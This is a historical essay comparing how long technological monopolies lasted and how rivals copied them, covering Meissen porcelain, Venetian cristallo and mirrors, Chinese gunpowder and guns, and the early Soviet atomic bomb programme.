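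Histories of Meissen often say that the factory divided its recipe, so that one man knew how to make the paste and another the glaze. This would have limited what a single defector could reveal, but it couldn't stop a rival from hiring several people or keep the kiln master from learning a great deal about how the pots behaved during firing.

In 1717 Claudius Innocentius du Paquier, an official of the imperial war council in Vienna, decided to open a porcelain factory. He recruited three men from Meissen: the painter Christoph Conrad Hunger; Just Friedrich Tiemann, who knew how to build kilns; and the kiln master Samuel Stöltzel, who had worked closely with Böttger since 1705 and brought the recipe for the paste. The Gardiner Museum's *Austrian Porcelain* attributes Du Paquier's success to "stealth and bribery". In May 1718 the emperor gave him the exclusive right to set up a porcelain factory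 in Vienna, and by about 1719 the factory was making hard-paste porcelain.

Sturm-Bednarczyk (2005), in *The Early Viennese Porcelain of Claudius Innocentius du Paquier*, denies that Vienna stole Meissen's recipe, on the grounds that Vienna's paste had a different chemical composition. She may be right about the composition, but the Metropolitan Museum considers the two pastes quite similar, and a kiln master who had spent years watching mixtures succeed and fail could adapt a recipe to new clay. Even if Vienna had its own recipe, it still counts as a copier because it learned to make porcelain with the help of Meissen's people.

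Vienna lost skilled workers in turn. Investors set up a factory at Höchst, near Frankfurt, in the mid-1740s, but it could not produce porcelain on a viable scale until J. J. Ringler arrived from Vienna. Heimann also lists factories in Venice from 1720, St Petersburg from 1747 and Strasbourg from 1751. Marchand writes that porcelain makers regularly engaged in industrial espionage and were competing on price by the 1760s.

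Makers who couldn't hire anyone from Meissen or Vienna had a harder time. The Chipstone Foundation's *An Eighteenth Century American True Porcelain Punch Bowl* explains that others in Britain and continental Europe began trying early in the eighteenth century but had to settle for soft paste because they did not know Böttger's materials and techniques. But some of them may just have had no kaolin nearby. Höchst is better evidence of what one worker could contribute, because the factory already existed when Ringler came.

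### The two monopolies compared

The table gives first-success intervals, using the Western definition of porcelain.

| Leader | Rival | Leader's first success | Rival's first success | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Korea | about 600 | fourteenth century, perhaps earlier | at most 700–800 |
| China | Japan | about 600 | early seventeenth century | about 1,000 |
| China | Europe | about 600 | 1708 | about 1,100 |
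| Saxony | Vienna | 1708 | about 1719 | about 11 |

Measured from when Meissen began production in 1710, the gap between Meissen and Vienna was slightly shorter, at about nine years. By either measure, China's monopoly over Europe lasted roughly a hundred times as long as Saxony's over Vienna.

Much of that difference comes from centuries in which Europeans were not trying to make porcelain. The Medici workshop opened 133 years before the Saxons succeeded, and Tschirnhaus needed 14 years, with long interruptions, from the time of his letter to Leibniz. Du Paquier needed about two years after deciding to open a factory. Saxony's secret was still much easier to copy than China's, but the gap is far smaller than a hundred to one.

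Stronger Chinese secrecy does not explain the rest. Jingdezhen barred strangers from staying overnight unless a resident vouched for them, but d'Entrecolles describes this as a precaution against disorder and theft. He was a foreigner, and he learned the process largely by asking. Merchants even sold petuntse, one of the raw materials, to Europeans, and laughed when they failed to make porcelain with it. Augustus put his factory in a castle and kept Böttger, its most famous employee, prisoner, but still lost the secret within about a decade.

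Du Paquier's great advantage was that he could hire people who had already made porcelain. His recruits came from a neighbouring German-speaking state, and between them they knew the paste and the kilns. They also knew what sort of clay to look for, which Tschirnhaus had spent years working out. A European hiring from China would have had to bring potters halfway around the world, and might have needed several, because each worker at Jingdezhen had a particular task. The Japanese took skilled potters by force in the 1590s, and within a few decades they were making porcelain, which they had imported for centuries.

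## How Venice lost its glass secrets

Venice was trying to keep its craftsmen at home long before Meissen lost its kiln master to Vienna. Buyers elsewhere in Europe particularly wanted two Venetian glass products, cristallo and large flat mirrors. Workshops on Murano, an island in the Venetian lagoon, made cristallo, a clear and almost colourless glass, from about 1450. Large flat mirrors were a Venetian speciality from around 1500. Emigrant workers took Venetian methods of making fine glass to northern Europe within about a century, but France learned to make Venetian mirrors only in the 1660s. Venice kept selling both products after its rivals could make them.

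### Why cristallo was hard to make

Glassmakers melted silica, from sand or crushed pebbles, with plant ash, which lowered the silica's melting point. Both ingredients contained iron, which tinted the glass green or yellow. Manganese cancelled the tint but left the glass slightly grey, so the best remedy was to start with less iron. The Venetians replaced sand with quartz pebbles from the rivers Ticino and Adige. *Secrets and Innovations of Venetian Glass* (Verità, 2013) explains that they then learned to purify the ash too. They ground and sieved it, dissolved it in boiling water, filtered out the iron compounds, which did not dissolve, and dried the liquid to a salt. Glass made with this salt looked like rock crystal.

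Angelo Barovier, a Murano glassmaker, is traditionally credited with inventing cristallo, Venice's clear glass, in about 1450. Francesca Trivellato's chapter in Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008) cites newer evidence that he perfected a technique that others had found earlier in the century.

Purifying the ash also removed calcium and magnesium, which protect glass from moisture. Anyone who followed the surviving Venetian recipes exactly would have made a beautiful glass that soon turned cloudy. But most Venetian luxury glass of the period is still in good condition, and chemical analysis shows that cristallo contains about half as much calcium and magnesium as the next best Venetian glass. Verità infers from the chemistry that the glassmakers mixed equal amounts of purified and unpurified material, though the Courtauld's *Craft and Composition*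 reports that some experts doubt whether much of such a fragile glass has survived. If Verità is right, a thief with a copy of the recipe would still have lacked an essential step.

Northern European glassmakers also had worse ash. They burned inland plants such as fern and beech, whose ash varied a great deal and contained more colouring impurities than the coastal plant ash Venice imported from Syria and Egypt. The imported ash was unusually consistent in composition. Verità's *Venetian innovations in glassmaking and their influence on the European glass history* considers this consistency critical because composition determines how stiff the molten glass is, and therefore what shapes a glassblower can make.

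Galileo's search for telescope lenses suggests how hard it was to match the quality of Murano's glass. In 1610 he persuaded the grand duke of Tuscany to build a furnace in Florence for lens glass. Eight years later he was asking a Venetian gentleman to find him good glass on Murano.

### Why mirrors were harder

A good mirror needed clear, flat glass, since any ripple would distort the reflection. Murano's glassblowers blew a large cylinder, opened it and flattened it into a sheet. Mirror makers in Venice then polished the sheet and pressed it onto tin foil covered with mercury. The two metals combined into a reflective layer that stuck to the glass.

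After 1570, the glassblowers and the mirror makers belonged to different guilds, so a rival who hired only glassblowers would still have had to learn how to finish the mirrors. Large mirrors were also difficult to make, because a glassblower could handle only so much molten glass at once.

### Murano's rules

In 1291 the Venetian government ordered the city's glassmakers to move their furnaces to Murano. The stated reason was the risk of fire, which was serious in a city built largely of timber. *Island of Glass* (Amato 1997) says the authorities also had a hidden motive, to control the glassmakers and protect their secrets. It cites no document for this, and the order came about 160 years before Venetian glassmakers developed cristallo. Whatever the motive, putting the furnaces on one island probably made the workers easier to watch.

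Murano's glassmakers struggled to keep secrets from their neighbours because all the furnaces stood along one street. Within a few decades, most of them knew how to make cristallo. They valued their recipe books enough to include them in dowries, and some stole from rival furnaces. Venice was therefore protecting a secret that many workshops shared, and any of their skilled workers could take it abroad.

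The guild's written rules contained little that would have helped a spy. The statutes of 1271 limited each furnace to three openings, allowed only beech and alder as firewood, and banned fern ash. Later versions contained even less about technique. The state also required permission to build a furnace (Bellanger 1999, *Monde verrier aux temps modernes*) and tried to reserve imported ash for Venetian glasshouses. This could not cut rivals off entirely, because suitable ash also came from Spain.

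Venice punished anyone who took glassmaking skills or raw materials abroad, but Trivellato writes that these harsh rules often failed to stop people. In a sales catalogue, which is weak evidence, the antiques dealer L'Antiquaire claims that the authorities could even hold a fugitive's family hostage.

Glassmakers also had reasons to stay. A company history by Viva Interiors describes a 1376 decree that let a nobleman who married a glassmaster's daughter still pass his title to their children. From 1660, merchants had to pay an annual subsidy to unemployed master glassblowers. A master without work is the most likely to accept a foreign offer, so the subsidy may have done more than the threat of punishment to keep skills in Venice, whether or not that was its purpose.

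### How emigrants spread cristallo

Other glassmaking centres in Italy and abroad tried hard to copy Venetian glass and lure away Murano's workers. Crouzet-Pavan, in *Le verre vénitien*, writes that Murano nevertheless dominated the international market for "a long century". More workers left illegally during the sixteenth century and set up glasshouses across Europe that used Venetian methods and made glass *à la façon de Venise*, in the Venetian style.

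Antwerp had a glasshouse making Venetian-style glass by about 1550. Jacopo Verzelini, a Venetian who had worked there, moved to London and took over a glasshouse in the early 1570s. Elizabeth I soon gave him a 21-year monopoly on making Venetian-style drinking glasses in England. Venice's own monopoly, which began around 1450, had therefore lasted about 100 years before Antwerp copied the craft. London followed about 25 years later.

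These dates may be too early for true cristallo, which was made with purified ash. A goblet can be Venetian in style without being cristallo, and Murano itself made some of its fine enamelled pieces from cheaper glass with unpurified ash. The emigrants certainly brought Venetian shapes and techniques, but it is less certain when each foreign glasshouse first made glass with the same composition as cristallo.

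Venice could not control all the Italians who knew how to make fine glass. Glassmakers from Altare, a town of about 1,000 people in Montferrat, in northwestern Italy, had been moving to France since the fifteenth century. *Corporation et politique au village* (Maitte 2001) notes that historians have long known of their role in French glassmaking. In the 1560s Ludovico Gonzaga, who held Altare, married Henriette of Nevers. Bagnasco (2024) writes that the marriage made it much easier for Altare's craftsmen to move to Nevers, in central France, where they made glass in the Venetian style.

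According to *Travail et quotidien des verriers italiens au service des Bonhomme*, 40 masters from Altare and 16 from Venice worked in Liège and three other cities of the Low Countries between 1626 and 1687. The Bonhomme family, who hired many of them, preferred men from Altare for everyday glass but chose a few Venetians to make luxury glass for the elite. About seventy-five years after Antwerp began making Venetian-style glass, the best Venetian workmanship was still scarce, or at least wealthy customers thought it was.

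Antonio Neri, a Florentine priest, published the first printed glassmaking manual, *L'Arte Vetraria*, in 1612. Emigrants had already been making Venetian-style glass abroad for about sixty years, so the book cannot explain how the craft first spread. Neri had watched Venetian masters at work and may have worked alongside them. Verità thinks he took most of the recipes from an older manuscript, but Neri also tested them himself. The book probably mattered more to people who wanted to invent a better glass. Christopher Merrett published an English translation with his own observations in 1662, and within fifteen years glassmakers in England and Germany had developed new kinds of crystal.

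### Colbert's mirror factory

Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, wanted France to make its own mirrors instead of buying them from Venice. In 1664 he had the French ambassador there, Pierre de Bonzi, try to recruit workers from Murano. Zecchin's *Le avventure dei vetrai muranesi emigrati in Francia* gives the best account of what followed. In June 1665 three Murano glassmakers, Antonio Cimegotto, Giovanni Civran and Gerolamo Barbini, helped beat up a priest. Afraid of being arrested, they accepted an offer from Marco Bormioli, who was on the island recruiting for Colbert.

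By August about ten men from Murano were in France, and in October Colbert founded the royal mirror factory in Paris. The Venetians stayed for almost three years. They did not want to teach the French their craft, but they gave away their secrets when drunk. Veve Glass's *Guerra degli specchi*, a glass seller's account, dates the first French mirror in the Venetian style to 1666 and adds that Colbert brought out the workers' wives as well.

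According to popular histories, Venice had some of these workers poisoned. Veve Glass claims that the Venetian ambassador, Giustinian, ordered a killing, and Amato writes more generally that glassmakers who left without permission risked being killed by professional assassins. Zecchin records only that one of the group died, without giving a cause, and that his death frightened the others. Workers who had heard stories about assassins might well have suspected murder, and Venice would have benefited from the suspicion whether or not it was true.

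Venice also promised the men that if they returned, it would not punish them, would pay for their journey and would let them open a factory with money from the mirror makers' guild. They returned, but the money for the factory never came and their business failed. In 1670 they asked to go back to France, and Colbert refused. He may not have trusted them, but most likely the French no longer needed them, because the men had already taught them their craft.

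France may have made some mirrors earlier. According to a marker at the site, reproduced in the Historical Marker Database's *Manufacture de Glaces de Reuilly*, Rivière Dufresny founded a mirror factory there in 1634. If his workers made good plates themselves instead of finishing imported glass, Venice's monopoly ended about thirty years sooner than the usual account suggests. But Colbert would then have had less reason to recruit glassmakers from Murano.

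The new factory did not hurt Venice immediately. Trivellato found that the number of master mirror makers in Venice rose from 712 in 1660 to 809 in 1672, and that French competition began to have an effect only then. France banned imports of Venetian glass that year, according to Art and Popular Culture's *Jean-Baptiste Colbert*, so Venice lost its French customers partly because of the ban.

### Casting

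At first the French had only caught up with Venice. The Hall of Mirrors at Versailles, begun in 1678, needed 306 separate panes, according to L'Antiquaire. Ten years later the French patented a method of pouring molten glass onto a large flat surface and then polishing it. This halved the production time and made much larger plates than anyone could blow. An English visitor to the Paris factory later saw mirrors three yards (about 2.7 metres) long, while one popular Venetian type measured 25 by 19 centimetres.

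Casting also replaced many skilled glassblowers with unskilled workers, so France no longer depended on the kind of people Colbert had worked so hard to recruit, but making large plates now required a large investment.

Murano did not adopt casting until the middle of the nineteenth century, more than 150 years after France. Its master glassblowers persuaded the state to ban foreign mirrors, including large ones that nobody in Venice could make. No Venetian merchant tried to set up a casting works, which would have cost far more than an ordinary glasshouse and would have had to compete with the French abroad. Venice was hardly a rival in casting, so the delay was not due to especially good French secrecy and is weak evidence of how long France could have kept the method from a city that wanted it.

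### Glass that replaced cristallo

Rivals took the market for fine glassware with glass that was cheaper than cristallo and at least as good. In England, George Ravenscroft, whose father had imported Venetian glass, perfected a brilliant lead glass in the 1670s. English furnaces had burned only coal since 1615 and could get considerably hotter than wood-fired ones. In 1676 Johann Kunckel developed another clear glass, made with potash instead of soda, and it became the speciality of Bohemia. Neither glass required the expensive ash from the Levant.

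Ravenscroft and Kunckel were not trying to reproduce cristallo, but Trivellato believes that both the English and the Bohemian glass owed a lot to emigrant Venetians and to Neri's book. A fully effective ban on emigration might therefore have delayed the substitutes as well as the copies.

Venice then had to copy its competitors. Ettore Bigaglia, who owned one of Murano's largest glassworks, recorded a recipe for an English type of crystal before he died in 1694. Murano was making potash crystal by about 1717, about forty years after Kunckel. Meanwhile, its merchants moved into glass beads and small mirrors, which needed little capital and used cheap labour, much of it done by women and immigrants. Beads sold in enormous quantities in West Africa and North America. Several European states tried to make them, but only Amsterdam made them on a scale comparable to Venice's. By the late eighteenth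 century, Venice made about twice as much glass as it had two centuries earlier, but very little of it was crystal.

### How long each monopoly lasted

The table uses rough first-success intervals. The dates for market leadership come from Trivellato's account, and all the starting dates are approximate.

| Product | Venice begins | Rival's first success | Interval in years | Venice loses its lead in the market |
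|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cristallo | about 1450 | Antwerp, about 1550 | about 100 | mid to late seventeenth century |
| Cristallo | about 1450 | London, early 1570s | about 125 | mid to late seventeenth century |
| Large mirrors | about 1500 | France, about 1666 | about 165 | after 1672 |

Venice led the market for fine glassware for at least a century after Antwerp began making it, but its mirror trade began to suffer only about six years after the French succeeded in making mirrors. The emigrants who made cristallo abroad used much the same methods as the workshops they had left, so they had no great advantage in cost or quality. Colbert's mirror factory had a protected home market and, later, a better process.

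The mirror monopoly also looks much weaker if it is measured from when Colbert began recruiting workers. He had the ambassador looking for them in 1664 and apparently had a mirror by 1666. Du Paquier needed about as long to make porcelain in Vienna.

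## How gunpowder and guns spread from China

China had guns first, but by the sixteenth century European guns were so much better that Chinese commanders copied them. The French likewise learned mirror-making from Venetians and then overtook them.

Gunpowder and the gun are separate inventions. Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. The saltpetre supplies the oxygen that makes the rest burn fast. A gun is a tube that uses the burning powder to shoot a projectile. Gunpowder took centuries to reach Europe from China, while the gun may have taken only about forty years.

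### Two starting dates

Chinese alchemists knew of a weak gunpowder before anyone used it as a weapon. One Taoist text, most of which probably dates from the ninth century, warns against heating sulphur, saltpetre and an arsenic mineral with honey, which would have supplied the carbon. People who tried it had burned their hands and faces, and even burned down the house.

The first known recipes for military gunpowder are in the *Wujing Zongyao*, a Chinese handbook of 1044. The Song dynasty, which then ruled most of China, commissioned it during a dispute with the Xia, a state on its north-western border. Sinvany (2015) points out in *The Invention of the First Gun* that the new weapons gave the Song no great advantage. The Xia defeated them and obtained a yearly payment of silk, silver and tea, so a neighbour watching that war would have had little reason to want gunpowder.

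The gun is harder to date because it developed gradually from the fire lance, a tube of bamboo or paper that shot flames a few metres. Defenders of the Song city of De'an used fire lances in 1132. Later makers added scraps of iron and pottery to the powder, and in 1259 an arsenal was making a bamboo lance that fired a wad of pellets. Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, counted a weapon as a true gun only if it had a metal barrel, explosive powder and a projectile that filled the bore. A smaller projectile lets much of the gas escape around it, which weakens the shot.

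The oldest gun whose date is certain was made in 1298 and comes from Xanadu, the Mongol summer palace. It weighs about six kilograms and carries a serial number. The website Weapons and Warfare, in what appears to be a chapter by the historian Tonio Andrade, infers that gunmaking was already a regular business by then. A smaller gun from Heilongjiang, in the north-east, is undated, but historians place it at about 1288 based on fighting nearby.

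Two bronze barrels from Gansu, in the north-west, may be much older. They have no inscriptions either, but their surroundings suggest that the Xia made them between 1214 and 1227. The larger one weighs 108 kilograms and still contained powder and an iron ball when it was found. The ball is about nine centimetres across and the muzzle twelve, so it blocked only 56 per cent of the opening. By Needham's definition that isn't quite a gun, though Sinvany thinks the ball was bigger before it rusted. He would put the first gun between 1127 and 1234, because rival states with the necessary materials were often at war in those years, but that is only circumstantial evidence.

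Even the later guns may not meet a strict definition of a gun. A specialist quoted in Archaeology's *Fire Lances and Cannons* thinks the Xanadu gun may have worked more like a fire lance.

### The Song embargo

The Song tried to keep gunpowder from their neighbours by controlling its ingredients. Historians usually date the first bans to the 1060s and 1070s, when the court forbade its subjects to sell saltpetre and sulphur to foreigners. Charcoal was not worth controlling, because anyone with wood could make it. Saltpetre was more important than sulphur, since gunpowder needs far more of it. The Song had limited sulphur themselves, and in 1084 they bought a large quantity from Japan.

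An embargo of this kind works only while the state imposing it controls the deposits. The Jurchen, a people from the north-east, founded the Jin state in 1115 and had conquered northern China within twelve years. Sinvany's maps show that the Song lost very productive saltpetre and iron regions to them. The Jin no longer needed to smuggle these materials, and they presumably acquired many of the people who knew how to use them.

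The Jin also learned quickly. When they attacked Kaifeng, the Song capital, in 1126, the defenders drove them off with gunpowder bombs. The Jin returned the next year with the same kind of bombs and took the city. That was 83 years after the military gunpowder recipes of 1044, but the Jin state had not existed for most of that time.

The Jin copied the Song's gunpowder weapons and within about a century had developed their own, which frightened the Mongols. By the 1230s they had iron-cased bombs, which Weapons and Warfare calls the most powerful gunpowder weapons yet invented. When the Mongols besieged Kaifeng in 1232, their miners dug into the base of the walls under thick leather screens. The Jin lowered bombs on iron cords and blew up both miners and screens. They also had an improved fire lance, made of sixteen layers of paper, with a flame more than ten feet long.

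The Mongols had bombs at the siege of Kaifeng in 1232 too. Liu Qi, a Jin scholar who wrote a memoir of the siege, described them raining down on the walls. The Mongols had first invaded the Jin in force in 1211, so they took at most 21 years to acquire gunpowder weapons. Much of their labour and expertise came from Chinese captives and recruits.

Meanwhile the Song, whose predecessors had written the recipes, struggled to supply their own troops. In 1257 the official Li Zengbo inspected the arsenals of the border cities. He thought a city needed several hundred thousand iron bombs and that a good workshop should make at least a couple of thousand a month. In one arsenal he found 85 bombs, 95 fire arrows and 105 fire lances. The enemy also knew how to make these weapons and had more of them, so the Song's knowledge no longer gave them much of an advantage.

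The Mongols completed their conquest of the Song in 1279. A year later, a spark set off the arsenal at Yangzhou. According to *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China* (2022), the blast killed a hundred people, left a crater ten feet deep and rattled roof tiles thirty miles away.

Chinese controls may have worked better against Korea. By the traditional account, the Koreans wanted gunpowder in the fourteenth century to fight Japanese pirates, but China treated the recipe as a state secret and restricted sales of saltpetre. An official named Ch'oe Musŏn bribed a Chinese merchant for the method in about 1375. Europeans had been writing about gunpowder for a century by then, so, as with silk, a distant people seems to have got the technology before a close neighbour did. It isn't clear, though, how hard the Koreans had tried to get it before the pirates became a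 serious threat.

### The powder goes west

Arabic writers called saltpetre "Chinese snow", which suggests that they learned of it from China. Hasan al-Rammah, a military engineer who died in 1295, wrote a treatise on horsemanship and war machines that explains how to purify saltpetre and includes gunpowder recipes from between 1240 and 1280.

A second article on Weapons and Warfare calls this the first such process and claims that Chinese powder had been too weak to explode because nobody in China could purify saltpetre. That is very hard to believe given the bombs at Kaifeng, and Chinese writers had described purification about seven centuries before anyone wrote about it in Arabic or Latin.

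EBSCO's *Handarms and firearms* dates the first definite European mention of gunpowder to 1267, when the English friar Roger Bacon described it in his *Opus Majus*. Bacon also recorded a formula in a letter on the secret workings of nature, written sometime between 1248 and 1267. Albertus Magnus, a German friar who died in 1280, described a powder for making "flying fire".

The 1267 date is better evidence of when knowledge of gunpowder reached Europe than of when anyone there used it. None of this proves that Europeans could make a useful explosive by then. Muslim Heritage, a site devoted to the achievements of Islamic civilisation, cites scholars who doubt that Bacon's recipe was correct or would have worked well.

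Gunpowder could have reached Europe by more than one route. European History Online's *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* suggests that Mongols or Arabs may have passed on the knowledge, or that it may have come back with the missions Europeans sent to the Great Khan's court in the 1240s and 1250s. The dates of those missions fit well with when Roger Bacon wrote about gunpowder.

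Muslim Heritage argues instead for a route through Spain. It traces Albertus's knowledge to the *Liber Ignium*, or "Book of Fires", a Latin collection of recipes that, in its view, was translated there from Arabic. But it says four of the book's gunpowder recipes may have been added in 1280 or 1300, too late for Bacon and probably for Albertus. The two routes are compatible, because a recipe short enough to fit in a letter could easily have arrived by both.

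### Did Europe copy the gun?

The earliest European picture of a gun, which the University of Oxford dates to 1326–7, is in a treatise on kingship that Walter de Milemete wrote in England in 1326. It shows a vase-shaped vessel shooting a large arrow. Written records of guns and gunners in Europe also begin in 1326. Guns had probably arrived only recently, because a well-travelled Venetian included none in a detailed equipment list he drew up for a crusade in 1321.

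The first reliable mentions of guns in the Middle East come from the 1360s, and in Russia from 1382, later than in Europe. If the Mongols carried the gun west, we would expect the opposite order, since these regions lie between China and Europe. Thomas Allsen, a historian of the Mongol Empire, found the late dates surprising, and they have led some historians to doubt that the gun spread from China to Europe at all. One textbook of military history concludes that the Chinese and the Europeans invented it independently.

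The gap may partly reflect ambiguous and sparse records. Arabic writers used the same word, *naft*, for gunpowder and for the older petroleum incendiaries, so it is often unclear which they meant. The historian Ahmad al-Hassan has argued from Arabic manuscripts that Egyptian troops used hand cannon against the Mongols in 1260, but the manuscripts are from the following century and most specialists reject his reading. The Mongols left few documents, and the official history of their dynasty in China contains little about military matters.

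Historians have also disagreed about whether the Mongols used gunpowder much in their western wars. Andrade attributes some of the disagreement to mistaken expectations. People look for guns knocking down stone walls, as they later did in Europe, but thirteenth-century gunpowder weapons mostly burned wooden structures and killed people. A chronicler who saw a catapult throw a burning ball might not have known or cared whether it contained saltpetre.

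The best evidence for copying is the shape of the early guns. A third article on Weapons and Warfare compares the European picture with a Chinese one that it dates to 1332. Both show a vase-shaped gun with an oversized arrow sticking out of its mouth, a design that two inventors would be unlikely to reach separately. The resemblance isn't conclusive. Anyone whose barrels kept bursting would learn to thicken the metal around the powder, which would make the gun look like a vase, and arrows were the obvious thing to shoot. But if Europeans invented the gun independently, they would have had to arrive at both features within a few decades of the gun's appearance in China.

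There is little evidence against the view that Europe got gunpowder and guns from China. Many Europeans once credited the gun to Berthold Schwarz, a German monk who supposedly discovered gunpowder while doing alchemy. No record from his lifetime mentions him, and later writers dated his discovery anywhere from 1250 to 1393. TheCollector, a popular history site, finds very little evidence of independent invention in Western Europe and notes that the Mongols employed Chinese engineers.

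Europeans may have copied only part of the gun. Needham thought that people in the Islamic world had fire lances by the late thirteenth century. If one of these, or a description of one, reached Europe, a metalworker could have replaced the tube with a bronze one and added a tight-fitting projectile. The idea of shooting things from a tube of powder would then be Chinese and the finished weapon European, much as with Saxon porcelain. I think some sort of copying is much more likely than independent invention, but no surviving document shows who brought what to Europe.

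### Why the gun travelled faster

The table shows roughly how long it took rivals to first copy each technology, counting from two starting dates. For gunpowder, the dates are those of the ninth-century alchemical text and the military recipes of 1044. For the gun, they are those of the Gansu barrels of 1214–27 and the Heilongjiang gun of about 1288.

| Technology | Rival | Rival's first evidence | Years from earlier start | Years from later start |
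|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder | Jin | 1127 | about 230–330 | 83 |
| Powder | Mongols | 1232 | about 330–430 | 188 |
| Powder | Middle East | 1240–1280 | about 340–480 | 196–236 |
| Powder | Europe | 1267 | about 370–470 | 223 |
| Powder | Korea | about 1375 | about 475–575 | about 330 |
| Gun | Europe | 1326 | 99–112 | about 38 |
| Gun | Middle East | 1360s | about 135–155 | about 70–80 |

Gunpowder took longer to reach Europe than the gun did, whichever dates we use, but how much longer depends heavily on whether the Gansu barrels count as guns. If they do, the gun took about a century to get there.

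One explanation is that the Mongols brought China and Europe into much closer contact. Hardly anyone travelled the whole distance before 1200, but envoys, merchants and captured craftsmen all did under the Mongols. The dates fit this explanation. Gunpowder stayed in East Asia for most of two centuries after 1044, but Bacon was writing about it only 35 years after the Mongols bombarded Kaifeng. The gun reached Europe about 38 years after the Heilongjiang example. Both technologies therefore seem to have taken about as long to reach Europe once the Mongols had them.

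Another explanation is that Europe already had gunpowder when the gun arrived. Someone who sees an explosion can't tell what is in the powder or how to purify the saltpetre, but anyone who looks at a gun can see that it is a metal tube, closed at one end, with a small hole for lighting the charge. That was most of what a European needed to know if he could already mix gunpowder and cast bronze.

The Middle East is a problem for both explanations. It had gunpowder recipes by 1280 and far more contact with the Mongols than England had, yet the earliest accepted evidence of guns there dates from about forty years after Milemete's picture. Either earlier evidence has been lost, or gunpowder and contact with the Mongols weren't enough without strong demand for guns.

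### China copies European guns

European gunmakers had developed heavy artillery by about 1480, within 150 years of adopting Chinese gun technology, according to a Reed College article on Andrade's work. China had no comparable guns.

Andrade's explanation is that Europeans were fighting more. The Ming dynasty had driven out the Mongols in 1368, and after 1424 its wars became much rarer and less intense. Over the same period, England fought France and Scotland and had civil war at home, and war was frequent in Germany, Italy and Spain, according to Imperial & Global Forum's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), a review of Andrade's book. The argument also fits the earlier period, when the Song, Jin and Mongols were fighting each other and Chinese weapons improved quickly. But the number of wars can't be the whole explanation, because the purpose of the guns also mattered. According to the Reed article,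 China sometimes ignored European ideas because they were of little use in Chinese conditions.

If Europe's lead over China in guns began in about 1480, it lasted only some forty years. Chinese and Portuguese forces fought off China's south coast in the early 1520s, and the Chinese commander, Wang Hong, is supposed to have met some Chinese who had lived among the Portuguese and knew how their guns worked. He persuaded them to cast guns for him. After defeating the Portuguese, he convinced the emperor to put "Frankish guns", as the Chinese called them, on the Great Wall. China copied the guns within a few years of their arrival on Portuguese ships.

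Like Du Paquier and Colbert, Wang Hong succeeded by finding people who already knew the work. Unlike Bacon's contemporaries, he could also draw on more than two centuries of Chinese gunmaking, so his gun founders had to learn a better design rather than a new craft.

China kept copying foreign guns. Andrade, quoted by Bookish.Asia, writes that the Ming adopted Portuguese and Japanese arquebuses, early long guns fired from the shoulder, in the mid-1500s, and advanced Western artillery in the 1600s. The Chinese called these heavy guns "red barbarian cannon", after their name for the Dutch. Chinese artillery then surpassed the European guns it was based on in some respects, and it helped Chinese forces defeat the Dutch and the Russians later in the century.

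Andrade calls the period from 1522 to the early 1700s an "Age of Parity". China's original monopoly did not stop Europe from getting ahead in the fifteenth century, because a head start protects only the version of a technology that the leader has at the time. Once Europeans could make guns, further progress depended on how much they used them and how much they were willing to spend. Europe's lead in guns was no more secure after 1522, because the Chinese had the foundries, the powder and a reason to catch up.

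## The American nuclear monopoly and the states that followed

Unlike the Ming gun founders, the Soviet Union began copying the American atomic bomb without the necessary factories or a secure supply of uranium. It still tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, only four years and six weeks after the first American test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945.

These were fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting heavy atoms, and the United States made few of them while it had the monopoly. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about a book by the historian David Holloway, puts the American stock at nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. For most of its monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders knew how small the stock was because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who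 had worked at Los Alamos, was spying for them. Stalin took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe despite the American monopoly.

### From a small laboratory to a crash programme

*David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) describes the early Soviet project. In October 1941 a Soviet agent passed Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a study of whether a bomb was possible, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. The work went slowly, and in early 1945 the project probably had no more than about a thousand people.

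On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. The following January he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

The Soviet crash programme took four years and nine days, almost exactly as long as the American monopoly lasted, because it began in response to the American use of the bomb.

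### What slowed the project

Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to buy up uranium ore around the world. General Groves, who ran both the trust and the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep the ore first from Germany and then from the Soviet Union. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo.

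The trust could only buy deposits that somebody had found. Before the war, uranium was useful mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had prospected for it. Most experts thought it was rare, but it turned out to be fairly plentiful. Groves also overestimated how much a rival needed rich ore, since poor ore took longer to process but was good enough. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a study of American atomic intelligence, explains that the Soviet Union had to use ore containing as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best ore under American control contained 50 per cent or more.

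The shortage still hurt the Soviet project badly at first. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where their uranium would come from, and they did not find large deposits until 1946, in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. They had also been searching Germany for ore that was already mined. American troops reached one store first and removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area about to join the Soviet zone. But the physicist Yulii Khariton found another 100 tons in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. If he was right, the United States lost a large part of the delay it was trying to impose because it missed this one store.

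Industry was the other main obstacle. Much of the Soviet Union's European territory lay in ruins, and from April 1946 the United States and its allies restricted exports of equipment that might help the project. Technical problems closed the first production reactor for a year. The Soviet test came two years after the 1947 date Kurchatov had originally promised, but it was still much earlier than American officials had expected.

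### What sped it up

Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. He took industrial plant from Central and Eastern Europe and supplied prisoners from the labour camps for construction. Scientists believed their lives depended on the first test. They later told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of the punishments they would receive if it failed, and used the same list to hand out medals after it succeeded. Holloway doubts the list existed but thinks the story shows how they saw their situation.

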